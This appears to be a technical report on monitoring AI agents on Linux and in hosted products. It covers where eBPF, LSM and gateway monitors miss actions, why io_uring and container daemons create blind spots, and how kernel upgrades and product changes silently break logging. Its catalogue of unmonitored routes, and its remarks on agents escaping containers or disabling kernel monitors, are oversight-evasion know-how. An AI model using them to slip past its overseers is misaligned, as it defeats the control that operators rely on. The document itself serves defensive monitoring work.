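These figures don't provide a fair ranking because the workloads differ. The only direct comparison is in *AgentLoupe*, which also ran AgentSight on its three tasks and again found an average overhead of 2.9%. AgentLoupe added only 1.6% with its spreading labels turned off, so most of its overhead comes from those labels, which handle delayed effects. Particular operations can also slow down much more than the average. With 100 rules, ActPlane increased the time to open a file from 0.6 to 13.4 microseconds. This will hardly affect an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model, but it may noticeably slow a program that opens millions of files.

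### Following child processes and containers

A kernel monitor has to separate the agent's events from all other events on the machine. Pirch and colleagues ran into this problem when they built an eBPF monitor to check whether their attacks on agents had succeeded. They needed to catch events immediately, because an agent might later undo a change and leave no sign of it.

One monitor initially followed a single process identifier, the number the kernel gives to a running process. When that process started another, the monitor could miss what the new one did. Containers were harder to follow. An agent starts a Docker container by sending a request to a background service, so the new processes descend from that service and not from the agent. Even a monitor that followed all the agent's descendants would miss them.

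The researchers added filters for every system call that creates a process, so the monitor also followed child processes. They also monitored all Docker-related commands on the system. They report that this covered every combination of agents, sub-agents and containerised tools in their study. Each agent had its own virtual machine, so there were probably few unrelated containers to confuse the results. On a shared server, the same approach would also collect other people's activity, and it might miss containers started by software other than Docker.

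If the harness runs every command in a known container, an operator can use control groups instead. These are sets of processes that Linux manages together, and a new process normally joins its parent's group. A monitor that selects events by group doesn't have to reconstruct the process tree, and it keeps working when a parent exits. *Agent-Warden* reports that a monitor relying on the tree may later link the surviving child to the wrong process, because the kernel assigns the child a new parent. Control groups don't help with work that the agent passes to a service outside the container. Tracking that work requires labels like AgentLoupe's or a separate record from the service.

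An operator can test a monitor's coverage with harmless actions. The agent should start a program that starts another, leave a program running after the tool call ends, and start a container if it has permission to. Each program and the container should write a file with a different name. If the monitor doesn't record one of the files, or can't link it to the agent, the operator has found a gap.

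### Hard to bypass but incomplete

Errico rates the kernel as the hardest placement to bypass, because an ordinary program can't avoid it. Yet ActPlane, which works in the kernel, missed eight of the 15 actions that Toyoda and colleagues replayed.

These findings are compatible because Errico's rating is about hooks that exist, while Toyoda and colleagues' results also reflect hooks that were missing. If a monitor has a working hook where the kernel decides whether to open a file, a program can't avoid it by using a different programming language or starting a child process.

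A monitor has only the eBPF hooks that its developers attached, so Errico overstates in writing that all the agent's system calls pass through them. The rating is also a judgment about designs, since Errico leaves measuring the different placements to future work.

The measurement is weak evidence that agents can easily avoid kernel monitoring, because all but one of the missed actions were tool calls, which a harness log would normally include. Errico also recommends combining a kernel monitor with one placed elsewhere, because alone it can't satisfy AARM's requirements. It can enforce fixed prohibitions but lacks the context to decide whether an action fits the user's request.

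*Governed MCP* (2026), which puts a gateway for tool calls inside the kernel, shows why an operator should ask for a list of hooks. It describes the gateway as always invoked, but in its own test the gateway covered 43 of 59 paths. It also names six system-call paths that still lack a check. Such a list is more useful than a general claim of kernel-level protection because an operator can compare it with the agent's inventory.

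### Which combination to choose

The choice depends first on what the operator controls. A company that uses an agent on a vendor's servers may have no access to the harness, network or kernel. Errico recommends that such a company ask the vendor for a hook that runs before every action, and put its own checks on the services the agent can reach.

On a laptop, the harness log is the natural place to start because the developer is present and knows what the agent should be doing. Monitoring the whole machine from the kernel would collect a lot of unrelated private activity, so it is better to run the agent's commands in a container and monitor only that. On macOS and Windows, Linux containers normally run inside a virtual machine. A Linux monitor can work inside that virtual machine, but it won't record what the agent does elsewhere on the laptop.

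For a hosted container, where to place the monitor depends mainly on who controls the host. If the operator controls it, a kernel monitor can select events by control group, while a gateway records the content of tool calls. If a cloud provider controls the host and doesn't offer kernel records, the operator should consider a service that gives each agent a virtual machine with its own kernel.

A high-risk research system needs a boundary that still holds if the agent gains full control of its environment. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) ran all its agents in virtual machines for this reason. Containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in it can let an agent escape. Security modules such as SELinux run inside the same kernel. A monitor inside the virtual machine can still record useful detail, but it should send its records out of the machine immediately. Operators who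 don't want to rely on the hypervisor can add a monitor on separate hardware.

| Deployment | Records to combine | Where to block actions | Main remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent on a laptop | Harness log; kernel monitor for the container that runs the agent's commands | Harness; network filter around the container | Tools and helper programs outside the container |
| Agent in a hosted container | Harness and gateway logs; host kernel monitor that selects events by control group | Gateway, with direct connections closed; LSM hooks | Work passed to outside services; kernel routes without hooks |
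| High-risk research system | Record of everything that crosses the virtual machine's boundary; kernel monitor inside it; transcript stored outside it | Virtual machine boundary, with default deny; LSM hooks inside | Data sent to permitted destinations; flaws in the hypervisor |

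## Switching off interfaces the agent does not need

An operator who finds an interface that the monitor does not cover can add a hook to the monitor or block the agent from using the interface. Blocking is often less work, because a default-deny rule needs only a list of what the agent may use, whereas a monitor needs a hook for every operation.

### Three calls or 61 operations

io_uring is an extreme case, with three system calls for the 61 operations that InfoQ reported in 2025. A developer who wants a monitor to cover io_uring has to work out how to record 61 operations, test each one, and look for additions in every new kernel. An operator who refuses the three calls doesn't have to do any of this.

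Suppose a monitor records 50 of io_uring's 61 operations. The other 11 are in its blind spot, and that number rises to 15 if the next kernel adds four that the monitor doesn't record. If the operator blocks io_uring, none of these operations is in the allowed set A, so none is in the blind spot before or after the upgrade.

The agent usually loses little when io_uring is switched off, because a program that can't use it to write a file will normally use the ordinary call, which the monitor records. The agent can still change the file, so an operator who wants to prevent that needs a separate rule about files.

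An operator can record io_uring requests instead of switching the interface off. *uringscope* (2026), a tool for observing io_uring, reconstructs every request on kernels from 5.15 to 6.17 and slows workloads limited by the storage or network device by 0.7% to 9.9%. But it depends on tracepoints that kernel developers may change between releases, so someone has to keep updating it. That maintenance is reasonable for a company whose database needs io_uring, but hard to justify for an agent that has no use for it.

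Removing unneeded interfaces also protects the kernel. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) argues that programs leave many system calls unused, and that each unused call is still a way to reach a flaw in the kernel. An agent that takes over the kernel can also disable any monitor inside it.

### What each control can decide

A seccomp filter applies to a process and everything it starts, which suits an agent's container. Docker applies one to its containers by default, and describes this default profile as an allowlist that blocks about 44 of more than 300 system calls. The profile blocks the call that loads eBPF programs. Because it is an allowlist, it also blocks any call that Linux introduces later until somebody adds that call to the list.

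Seccomp can't examine data that a program passes by pointer. In spring 2026, Docker wanted to stop containers from using a flawed part of the kernel's cryptography interface (Docker, 2026). Seccomp could block the socket for this interface in the ordinary call, but not in an older call that combines many network operations and passes its arguments by pointer, so Docker blocked the older call completely. This broke networking for many 32-bit programs. Docker then restored the older call and added AppArmor and SELinux rules that check the socket when the kernel creates it, whichever call the program used. These rules work only on machines where AppArmor or SELinux is active.

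Linux 6.6 introduced kernel.io_uring_disabled, a system-wide setting that controls who can create io_uring queues. Cascardo (2023), in *[OEM-6.1, Lunar 1/1] io_uring*, who brought the setting to some of Ubuntu's older kernels, lists its three values: 0, the default, lets any process create queues; 1 allows only privileged processes and members of a chosen group to do so; and 2 blocks everyone. The setting applies to every container that shares the kernel. It doesn't close existing queues, so trackr.live advises applying it early in the boot process.

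LSM policy can be more selective. Moore (2023) explains in *Re* that SELinux already controls which processes may create an io_uring instance and map its queues into memory. An administrator can therefore block io_uring for the agent's processes but leave it available to a database on the same machine.

Moore was answering developers who wanted to add an LSM hook that would run when a program sets up io_uring. A Google engineer had argued in 2022 that it was hard to tell which io_uring flaws the existing checks would keep out of an attacker's reach, and that a single check at setup would remove that uncertainty. Moore asked for a real example of useful work with io_uring that the existing permissions couldn't control. Another developer replied that protecting files from unauthorized access is a different problem from protecting the kernel against flaws in io_uring. The existing hooks are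 enough to control or record access to files, but a check at setup is a simpler and more easily verified way to keep an agent away from faulty kernel code. Linux 6.15 added such a hook in 2025.

Landlock lets a harness without administrator rights restrict a program. *Sandlock* (2026), a sandbox for code that agents run, uses it to restrict access to files, network connections and communication between processes. Sandlock also adds a seccomp filter that refuses system calls that Landlock has no equivalent rule for. For some calls with arguments in the program's memory, a supervising process copies the arguments, checks the copy and uses it to carry out the call itself, so the program can't change the arguments after the check.

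An operator can also give the agent a different kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which the operator can build without io_uring. gVisor, a sandbox for containers, handles a program's system calls in a separate kernel that runs as an ordinary process. In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer akingscote (2026) prefers to nest gVisor inside other layers, with monitoring throughout. The host's io_uring setting has no effect inside a virtual machine, so the extra kernel needs its own settings and monitor.

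| Control | What it can decide | Where it applies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp allowlist | Which system calls to accept, and some argument values | A process and its children | Requests in io_uring's queues; data passed by pointer |
| io_uring setting | Who may create io_uring queues | Everything on one kernel | Queues that already exist |
| SELinux or AppArmor policy | Which processes may use which objects | Processes with a given label or profile | Kernel routes without a hook |
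| Landlock | Which files, connections and other processes a program can reach | A program and its children | Operations for which Landlock has no rule |
| Separate or reduced kernel | Which interfaces exist at all | One virtual machine or sandbox | Whatever the operator shares with the host |

### Who restricted io_uring and why

Google pays researchers who find and exploit flaws in the Linux kernel. In June it reported that 60% of the submissions over the past year had exploited io_uring, and that it had paid about $1 million for those (Google, 2023). Every submission that got past Google's experimental defences had used io_uring. Google concluded that io_uring was "safe only for use by trusted components".

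*Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring* (Koczka, 2023) reports that Google disabled io_uring in ChromeOS and on its production servers. On Android, Google used a seccomp filter to keep apps from reaching io_uring and planned to use SELinux to limit it to a few system processes. Google was still considering whether to disable it by default in GKE Autopilot, a managed service for running containers.

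The 60% is a share of the exploits that researchers submitted, not of all kernel flaws or of real attacks. Researchers choose where to look, and a new interface with a few known flaws probably attracts more researchers. Google also credited io_uring's developers with fixing problems promptly. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous io_uring will be in later years, but it was a good reason to keep untrusted code away from it in 2023. That reason also applies to an agent that runs code from a model and from downloaded packages.

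Container developers eventually reached the same conclusion. A reader commenting on LWN's *Operations restrictions for io_uring* (2020) pointed out that Docker's default profile let containers use io_uring. Since the profile is an allowlist, somebody must have added the calls to it within 14 months of io_uring's release. An allowlist protects a system only as long as its maintainers are cautious about what they add.

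Docker now blocks all three calls, citing flaws that programs can exploit to break out of containers. containerd, the software underneath Docker and many other container systems, removed the calls from its default allowlist in version 2.0. Its maintainers explain that researchers had linked so many kernel exploits to io_uring that they could no longer recommend it as a default.

Red Hat at first left io_uring out of Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) 9 because it was "not yet ready for enterprise use" (Moyer, 2021, *Disable io_uring*). In the patch itself, *RHEL*, Moyer cites io_uring's very active development and promises to reconsider at each minor release. Red Hat later included io_uring as a Technology Preview, a label for features that it doesn't yet fully support. According to Red Hat's *mark io_uring tech preview*, RHEL 10 keeps io_uring disabled until an administrator changes the setting.

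These organizations restricted io_uring because of flaws in the kernel, and none gave monitoring as a reason. Closing a blind spot was a side effect, so they could lift the restrictions once they consider io_uring's code mature, even if many monitors still can't record its operations.

### Where the defaults do not apply

| Source of the default | Position in 2026 | What it does not protect |
|---|---|---|
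| Docker | Refuses the three io_uring calls | Containers with another profile or none; programs outside containers |
| containerd 2.0 and later | Refuses the three io_uring calls | The same |
| RHEL 9 and 10 | Technology Preview, disabled by default | Machines where an administrator has enabled it |
| Ubuntu | Available to every process | Any process without another restriction |

Google's restrictions cover its own products and servers, so they don't help someone who runs an agent on an ordinary Linux machine.

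Docker lets users start a container without its seccomp profile, and people do this when a program fails for no obvious reason. An agent's container may instead have a custom profile that is years old. So the operator should check the running container, not the documentation of the software that started it. Moyer suggested that Red Hat's testers run a program that uses io_uring, such as the disk benchmark fio, and confirm that it can't create the queues.

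The test has to cover every place where the agent can act. In the earlier example of a company with a coding agent, the agent's shell commands run in a container, but the harness and its built-in file tools run outside it. If the machine runs Ubuntu, Docker's profile blocks io_uring for the shell commands, but the harness can still use it. Setting kernel.io_uring_disabled to 2 on the machine blocks it for both.

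### Restricting io_uring for one task

Until 2026, an operator relying on seccomp had to allow all of io_uring or none of it, because seccomp can't read the requests in the queue. *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions* (Axboe, 2026) proposed a solution on January 8.

io_uring already had a way to restrict operations, but it depended on the program that used the queues. The program had to create them in a disabled state, register a list of permitted operations and then enable them. This is useful for a careful developer who wants to limit the damage from a bug. It doesn't help a harness that runs code from a model, because the harness can't rely on that code to restrict itself.

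The final version, *Merge tag 'io_uring-bpf-restrictions.4-20260206'* (Axboe, 2026), attaches the restrictions to a task, the kernel's term for a running process or thread. They apply to any queues that the task or its children create. A process can add restrictions later but can't loosen existing ones. The harness can therefore set the filters before it starts the agent's program, and that program can't remove them.

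The filters can also check some details of a request, such as the type and protocol of a new socket, or the options for opening a file, including whether it would be opened for writing. The kernel copies these details into its own memory before the filter runs, so the program can't change them between the check and the operation. But the filter doesn't receive the file's name, so a rule about particular files still needs Landlock or another security module.

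The kernel allows any io_uring operation that has no filter, unless the operator chooses an option to block them. With this option, the running kernel blocks every operation it supports that has no filter. A later kernel also blocks any new operations, even if nobody has updated the filters. An operator who leaves the option off has to review the filters after every kernel upgrade.

Linux 7.0 includes this work, but older kernels don't. Software that starts containers has to install the filters, and Docker's documentation still lists io_uring as blocked entirely. The code is also new, and the Linux kernel (2026) change log lists a fix to the per-task restrictions from the end of July. For most agents, refusing io_uring completely is still simpler. The filters make more sense for an agent that has to run software that depends on io_uring.

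### Software that stops working

The most obvious drawback of removing io_uring is lost speed. A busy database may lose much of the speed it gained from io_uring, but most agents probably won't run noticeably slower. An operator can check this by timing the agent's usual tests with and without it.

Some programs don't start when io_uring is blocked. In *io-uring syscalls blocked by default on containerd > 1.7.0 security profiles*, the user marklomas reported that Quilkin, a proxy for game servers, crashed at startup when the container profile refused io_uring. Other programs switch to ordinary system calls without trouble. In *libstore/build*, Wohlschlager (2024) blocked io_uring in the sandbox that the package manager Lix uses to build software, reasoning that nobody could be sure future io_uring operations would be safe. He said the block had not caused problems in practice, which is encouraging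 for coding agents because they also spend much of their time building software.

An allowlist can also break programs unrelated to the interface the operator wanted to block. The best-documented case began when glibc, the standard library that most Linux programs use, switched to a newer system call, clone3, for starting threads. Docker's profile at the time had no rule for clone3, so it blocked the call. Gravi and Berrangé (2021), in *[20.10 backport] seccomp*, explain why blocking it was so damaging.

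When the kernel doesn't recognize a call, it returns a "not implemented" error. On older kernels, glibc handled this error by using the older call, clone, instead. But Docker's filter returned "operation not permitted", which glibc treated as fatal. Programs in the affected containers couldn't start threads, even though the profile still allowed clone.

runc, which starts Docker's containers, already had a safeguard against this. Linux numbers its system calls roughly in the order it adds them, so runc returns "not implemented" for any call with a higher number than those in the filter. This normally identifies calls that are newer than the filter, but it didn't work for clone3, apparently because the profile already mentioned a call with a higher number.

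Docker's seccomp profile permits clone but checks its options, because some of them create new namespaces. clone3 takes the same options in a structure in the program's memory, which seccomp can't read, so Docker couldn't allow clone3 without losing that check. Docker's developers therefore made the filter return "not implemented" for clone3. glibc then used clone instead, and the filter could check its options. Docker 20.10.10 included the change.

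In the meantime, some users got their programs working by turning off the seccomp profile or running the container with full privileges. Either workaround removes far more protection than one missing rule. A refusal that breaks ordinary work can therefore leave an agent less restricted than before, unless somebody is responsible for fixing the rule quickly.

The type of error matters for io_uring too. RHEL 9 originally returned "not implemented", while the system-wide setting returns "operation not permitted". A program that handles one of these errors may crash on the other, so the operator should test with the control that the agent will run under.

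### From observed use to a default-deny rule

An operator can turn the inventory of an agent's interfaces into a default-deny policy in four steps.

1. **Observe normal use.** Run the agent on its usual work and record which system calls its programs make. The recording should cover at least one full cycle of rare jobs, such as a monthly release. For io_uring, it is enough at this stage to record which programs set up queues. Clark (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating io_uring Abuse for Malware Evasion*, likewise advises checking for legitimate use before blocking it.
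2. **Refuse the rest.** Start from the container software's current default profile and remove what the agent doesn't need. If nothing on the machine uses io_uring, set kernel.io_uring_disabled to 2 as well. For system calls newer than the profile, return "not implemented" so that programs can use an older call.
3. **Test the workload.** Run the agent's usual tasks again, and repeat the tests with the next version of its container image, because a library update can introduce new system calls. Then confirm from inside the container, and from the harness, that a program can't create io_uring queues.
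4. **Record exceptions.** Give each one an owner and a review date, and limit it to the program that needs it.

A recording contains only what the agent happened to do, so a policy that allows exactly the recorded calls will probably be too strict. It can also be too permissive, because some of the recorded calls may be unsafe. For this reason, *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system that checks coding agents' system calls, bases the 60 allow rules in its default profile on the usual layout of Unix files and assumptions about what to trust, as well as recorded calls. A pair of language models judges requests that the profile doesn't cover. This is more flexible than a fixed list, but the models can make mistakes, so it is better suited to deciding on individual files than to blocking an interface that the agent never needs.

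Osmocom, an open-source project for mobile networks, offers a useful example of how to make an exception. In *seccomp_profile*, osmith first copied Docker's default profile into the project unchanged, then re-enabled io_uring in a separate change. Anyone who reviews the second change can see exactly what the project added. However, the copy doesn't receive later improvements to Docker's profile. A copy from before May 2026, for instance, lacks Docker's new rule about cryptography sockets. The owner of an exception should therefore compare the copy with the current default at every review.

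Suppose the company with the coding agent finds that its test database won't start without io_uring. It could allow io_uring in the agent's container, but every program the agent writes could then use it. It is better to run the database in its own container and let the agent connect to it over the network. The company also has to set kernel.io_uring_disabled to 1 instead of 2 and put the database's account in the permitted group, because an exception in the seccomp profile has no effect while the kernel refuses io_uring to everyone. The record might look like this:

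| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Interface | The three io_uring system calls |
| Program | Test database, in a separate container |
| Reason | The current version does not start without io_uring |
| Remaining record | Kernel monitor on LSM hooks; the database's own query log |
| Owner | Head of the database team |
| Review date | March 1, 2027 |
| Condition for removal | A database version that can use ordinary system calls |

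If the owner doesn't renew the exception by the review date, the company should restore the default profile in a test environment and run the database's tests. They may pass, because a newer version of the database may no longer need io_uring.

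## Keeping the monitor working when the platform changes

An upgrade can add an interface that the monitor doesn't watch, as Linux 5.19 did when it shipped io_uring's device commands without an LSM hook. It can also change something inside the kernel that an existing hook depends on, so the monitor stops recording an operation it used to cover. An operator can often find a new interface by comparing lists of interfaces, but usually has to test the monitor to find a broken hook.

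### Why new kernels break eBPF programs

Ordinary programs seldom break when the kernel changes, because kernel developers promise to keep system calls working. Alden (2025) reports in *In search of a stable BPF verifier* that eBPF programs have no such promise, and that new kernels do break them.

A monitor that logs deleted files might attach an eBPF program to the kernel's internal function for deleting a file and read the file's name from the second argument. That argument had a different form before Linux 4.15, so on an older kernel the program would load normally but record the wrong name.

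Most eBPF developers now use Compile Once, Run Everywhere (CO-RE), which adjusts a program to the running kernel as it loads. This handles data that has moved within a structure, but it can't replace a function that no longer exists, so developers have to anticipate such changes and write an alternative.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Unstable Foundations of eBPF-Based Kernel Extensions*, measured how often these problems arise. Their tool, DepSurf, compares the functions, data structures, tracepoints and system calls that an eBPF program uses with those in a kernel image, and reports any that are missing or different. They collected 25 Ubuntu kernel images covering 17 versions over eight years, five processor architectures and five configurations.

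Of 53 eBPF programs checked against 21 of these images, 83% had at least one mismatch. The nine programs with none were generally the simpler ones.

The 83% figure is the share of programs that use at least one thing that is missing or different on any of the 21 images, including images for other processors. It isn't the chance that an upgrade will break a monitor. A mismatch may be harmless if the program has an alternative. Also, 52 of the 53 programs are performance tools from one collection.

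The other program is Tracee, the security monitor that Toyoda and colleagues used as their reference in guardscope. On at least one image, 16 of the 67 kernel functions Tracee uses had different arguments or return values, and 14 of the 67 had calls that a hook would miss. Zhong and colleagues didn't measure how many events Tracee lost as a result, but even a monitor used as a reference needs testing on the kernel where it will run.

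### Which mismatches fail silently

Some mismatches come from changes to the kernel's source code, and others from its configuration or from the compiler. Compilers often inline short functions, which means copying their instructions into the code that calls them. If the compiler inlines every call to a function, an eBPF program has nothing to attach to and reports an error. If it inlines only some calls, the program attaches successfully but doesn't run for those calls.

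| Mismatch | How common it is | Effect on the eBPF program | Error message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function or tracepoint removed | Up to 10% of functions and 5% of tracepoints between Ubuntu's two-yearly long-term releases | Can't attach | Yes |
| Function inlined everywhere | Up to 36% of functions in one kernel | Can't attach | Yes |
| Function altered and renamed by the compiler | Up to 16% of functions in one kernel | Can't attach | Yes |
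| Function's arguments or return value changed | Up to 6% of functions between long-term releases | May read the wrong data | Usually not |
| Data changed to a different but compatible type | Some of the up to 18% of structures that change between long-term releases | Misreads a value | No |
| Function inlined in some places | Up to 11% of functions in one kernel | Misses some events | No |
| Several copies of a function with the same name | Up to 12% of functions in one kernel | Attaches to one copy and misses the others | Only since Linux 6.6 |

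Missing records are harder to notice than wrong ones, because every record in the log looks correct. In one of the paper's examples, a program attached to the function that flushes a file to disk would record requests made through the older asynchronous interface but miss those made through ordinary system calls.

LSM hooks change too. Linux has more than 150, and each long-term release adds 9% and removes 2% on average. That is roughly 14 new hooks every two years, and a monitor won't use them until its developers attach code to them. If the arguments of an existing hook change, a program that enforces a policy may read the wrong data and allow an operation it should block.

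Even a mismatch that produces an error can take a long time to fix. The eBPF tool biotop measures how long disk operations take, using one kernel function that runs at the start of each operation and another that runs at the end. A routine change during the development of Linux 5.16 made the compiler inline both, so biotop could no longer attach to them. A user reported the error a year later. Developers first tried attaching to the functions that these two call, but the compiler had inlined one of those as well. They then added two tracepoints to the kernel. A major distribution included the tracepoints two years after the original change, and biotop still didn't work on several of the kernels released in between.

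Small updates can also cause trouble. Developers regularly copy fixes from the newest kernel into older ones that people keep for years. According to Alden, the kernel developer Shung-Hsi Yu warned that these copied fixes get less review and that their testers don't systematically test eBPF. A commenter on Alden's article runs an automatic check that an eBPF program loads on several kernels, which caught a fault in an update to Linux 6.6. The check takes little effort and is worth adopting, but it finds only the mismatches that produce an error.

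*Is Upstream Really Enough?* (Tada, 2025) describes similar difficulties in cars and industrial machines, where the kernel and the eBPF tools often follow different upgrade schedules. Each new version of either adds combinations to test.

Before an upgrade, an operator can run DepSurf on the monitor's compiled programs or ask the vendor for the report. DepSurf takes about 104 seconds to analyze a kernel image and less than a second to check a program against the results. It can't detect when a function keeps its name and arguments but behaves differently, so the monitor still needs testing even if the report is clean.

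### Two monitors on changing kernels

ActPlane loaded on Linux 6.17 but not on 6.8 or 7.0, so Toyoda and colleagues had to run it on a separate machine with a fixed kernel version. They don't explain the failures. One failing kernel was older than 6.17 and the other was newer, so vendors should list the versions they have tested instead of only saying that a monitor needs "version X or later". Staying on one kernel version is sensible in an experiment, but on a company's server it also holds back security fixes.

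*uringscope* shows how a developer can prepare for kernel changes. The tool depends on io_uring's tracepoints, which changed several times between Linux 5.15 and 6.17.

| Change | Linux version | How uringscope handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed the tracepoint for submitted requests | 5.18 to 6.0 | Chooses between two versions of its own program |
| Moved the label that identifies a request | 5.19 | Reads the label from whichever place exists |
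| Added tracepoints for overflows, incomplete writes and delayed work | 5.19 to 6.1 | Uses each one if it exists, and otherwise turns off the related feature |
| Combined several details of a completed request into one argument | 6.17 | Uses another version of its program |

uringscope examines the running kernel when it starts and chooses the right programs. It then prints a summary of which features are active and which program each one uses. An operator can compare this summary before and after an upgrade, which is much more informative than a message that the monitor is "running". On Linux 5.15, for example, uringscope still works but produces only counts for some of the details it can attribute to individual requests on newer kernels.

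The developer also designed nightly tests for Linux 5.15, 6.1, 6.6, 6.8, 6.12 and the current development version. Each test starts the kernel, runs a workload with known results and checks that the expected features are available. It also saves the format of each tracepoint, so a developer can see what changed.

This preparation reduces the work but doesn't eliminate it. Linux 6.17 came out after the developer had written uringscope, and supporting it took about 40 more lines of code.

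uringscope also reports its own missing data. One counter shows how many events it dropped because it couldn't pass them on quickly enough. Another shows how many completed requests had no recorded start. In the heaviest test, it recorded 36,838,423 requests starting and 36,838,148 finishing. The remaining 275 were still in progress when the test ended, so the numbers matched exactly, and both counters were at zero. A buyer should ask whether an agent monitor has similar counters, because without them a log with dropped events looks the same as a complete one.

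uringscope's slowdown of 0.7% to 9.9% rose to 31.9% when the processor was the bottleneck instead of the storage device. These figures are for the default mode, which keeps totals rather than a record of each request. A security log would normally need the detailed mode, which reduced throughput by 49.5% when the processor was the bottleneck. The low figures are therefore a poor guide to the cost of a complete log.

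### New features in agent products

Agent products change faster than kernels, and their vendors often control both the new feature and the log that should cover it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can find and summarize a company's files, normally records the files it used in an audit log. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarized a file without listing it there.

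According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman found the flaw by accident. He was making ordinary requests to test a product that reads the audit log when he noticed that an expected record was missing. Whether the access was logged seems to have depended on how Copilot presented its answer, when it should have depended only on whether Copilot had read the file. Microsoft's usual record of a user opening a file didn't fill the gap, because Microsoft deliberately logs access through Copilot as a different kind of event.

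heise online's *AI assistant* reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had drawn attention to the problem at a security conference in August 2024. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on August 17, 2025, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. It told Korman that it didn't plan to notify customers.

Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test made a few days later, in which the audit record listed the files Copilot had used. This was only one test, but it is independent evidence that the fix works. Companies still can't tell from the fix which earlier records are incomplete, so investigators should be careful with Copilot logs from before August 18, 2025.

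Audit logs can also be late to cover how administrators manage agents. Microsoft (2025) announced that, from late October 2025, its main audit log would include actions such as deploying or updating a Copilot agent.

Anthropic documented a monitoring gap from early on in Claude Cowork, its agent that can work with a user's files and online services. In March 2026, *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* stated that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, Anthropic's service for retrieving records. It advised companies that needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work. But Cowork was on by default, so a company that changed none of its settings could end up with an agent that its existing audit process didn't cover.

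Anthropic has since closed much of this gap. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026) reports that on August 11, 2026, Anthropic added functions for retrieving sessions. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta version for Enterprise customers, and its current help page confirms that the Compliance API captures Cowork sessions.

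According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, these records include the user's prompts, Claude's answers, and the text of tool calls and results, but "not what occurred on the device". They leave out Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud or go through another company's cloud platform. If a company moves its developers from Claude Code on laptops to the cloud version, it will stop getting these transcripts even though the developers still use Claude Code.

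The word "audit" can also be misleading. Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes audit log export as a separate, much narrower feature that doesn't include the content of chats or files. An operator should therefore check which service covers a new feature, not only whether it is "in the audit log".

Sometimes an upgrade keeps the events but removes their content. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes how to send Cowork events to a company's own logging system. Some older versions of the desktop app include prompt text and tool inputs unless an administrator turns this off, while newer versions include them only if an administrator turns this on. The new default is better for privacy, but a company's search for dangerous commands in its log may stop working after an update, even though events keep arriving.

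### What to do before and during an upgrade

The operator should first save the old version's lists of system calls, io_uring operations, LSM hooks, harness tools and session types, then compare them with the new version's. Every addition needs a row in the inventory, marked unknown. Entries that were removed or renamed also matter if the monitor uses them.

Next, somebody should go through the release notes and sort the changes with three questions:

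- Can the agent use this change to produce an effect?
- Is the change on by default?
- Does it alter what an existing record contains?

A change with any "yes" answer needs a test or a block before the upgrade, and the others can wait. Release notes work well for announced features, and Cowork's documentation would have been enough to warn a careful reader. Release notes are much less useful for internal changes such as the one that broke biotop, and they generally don't cover which functions the compiler will inline.

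The operator therefore also needs a set of harmless test actions and should write down in advance how many records each one should produce, what they should contain and how soon they should arrive. For example, a test might create ten files with distinctive names and expect ten records with those names within a minute. Fewer than ten records can mean that the monitor missed events, and wrong names can mean that it is reading the wrong data. The time limit should be longer for records that arrive slowly, such as Anthropic's transcripts, which typically take a few minutes to appear.

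Each effect should have several tests that use different programs, because inlining a function in some places hides only those calls to it. At least one test should be an action that the monitor has to refuse, as in guardscope. The whole set should be run on the old version first, because if a test also fails there, the upgrade isn't the cause.

If a record is missing on the new version, the operator should keep the agent on the old version, but not indefinitely, because the upgrade may include security fixes. If the upgrade is urgent, the operator can install it and either block the affected interface or keep the agent switched off until the monitor works.

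An operator usually can't hold back an update to a hosted product. Korman noticed that Copilot's behaviour had already changed on July 10, 2025, more than three weeks before Microsoft told him when the full fix would arrive. It makes sense to run the test actions on hosted products every day and turn off any feature whose records disappear.

The operator also has to decide what the agent may do while the monitor is down. For most agents that can change files or use the network, it is safest to allow nothing. The operator should stop or pause the agent's whole container, not just the harness, because programs the agent started earlier may keep running. The next steps are to restart the monitor, run the test that it must refuse, and only then restart the agent. The operator also needs to separately pause any jobs the agent has left with an outside scheduler.

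An unplanned monitor failure needs an automatic response. The monitor can send the harness a signal every few seconds, and the harness can refuse new tool calls when the signal stops. An agent that only reads public documents could reasonably continue if it has no way to write files or send data. Seccomp filters stay active when an eBPF monitor stops, so any interfaces the operator has blocked with them remain blocked. The operator should record when the outage began and ended, or someone may later take the empty log as evidence that the agent did nothing.

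### An upgrade with one interface missing from the list

Suppose the company with the coding agent plans to upgrade its kernel and harness together. Its inventory lists 40 interfaces open to the agent, and the monitors observe all of them.

Comparing the old and new lists shows seven additions: four system calls, two io_uring operations and one harness tool. The container's allowlist blocks the new system calls, and the company has already blocked io_uring, so the agent can't use these six. The company wants to use the new tool, so it adds a row to the inventory and writes a test, which brings the total to 41.

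On a test machine, 38 of the 41 tests pass. Two fail because one of the kernel monitor's programs didn't load, and the monitor reports this when it starts. In the third failing test, two programs rename five files each, but the monitor records only five of the ten changes and reports no error. A test that only checked whether any record arrived would have passed.

The company delays the upgrade for eight days while the monitor's vendor fixes both faults. All 41 tests then pass. The company stops the agent's container, installs the upgrade and restarts the monitor. After the monitor blocks the forbidden test action, the company restarts the agent.

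But the new harness also lets a plugin run a script outside the container at the end of each session. This feature is in a settings file, not in the list of tools, and the release notes mention only "plugin improvements". Nobody has added it to the inventory, and neither monitor records what the script does.

| Stage | Interfaces listed | Interfaces observed | Coverage according to the inventory | Actual coverage |
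|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 40 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| First test of the new version | 41 | 38 | 93% | 90% |
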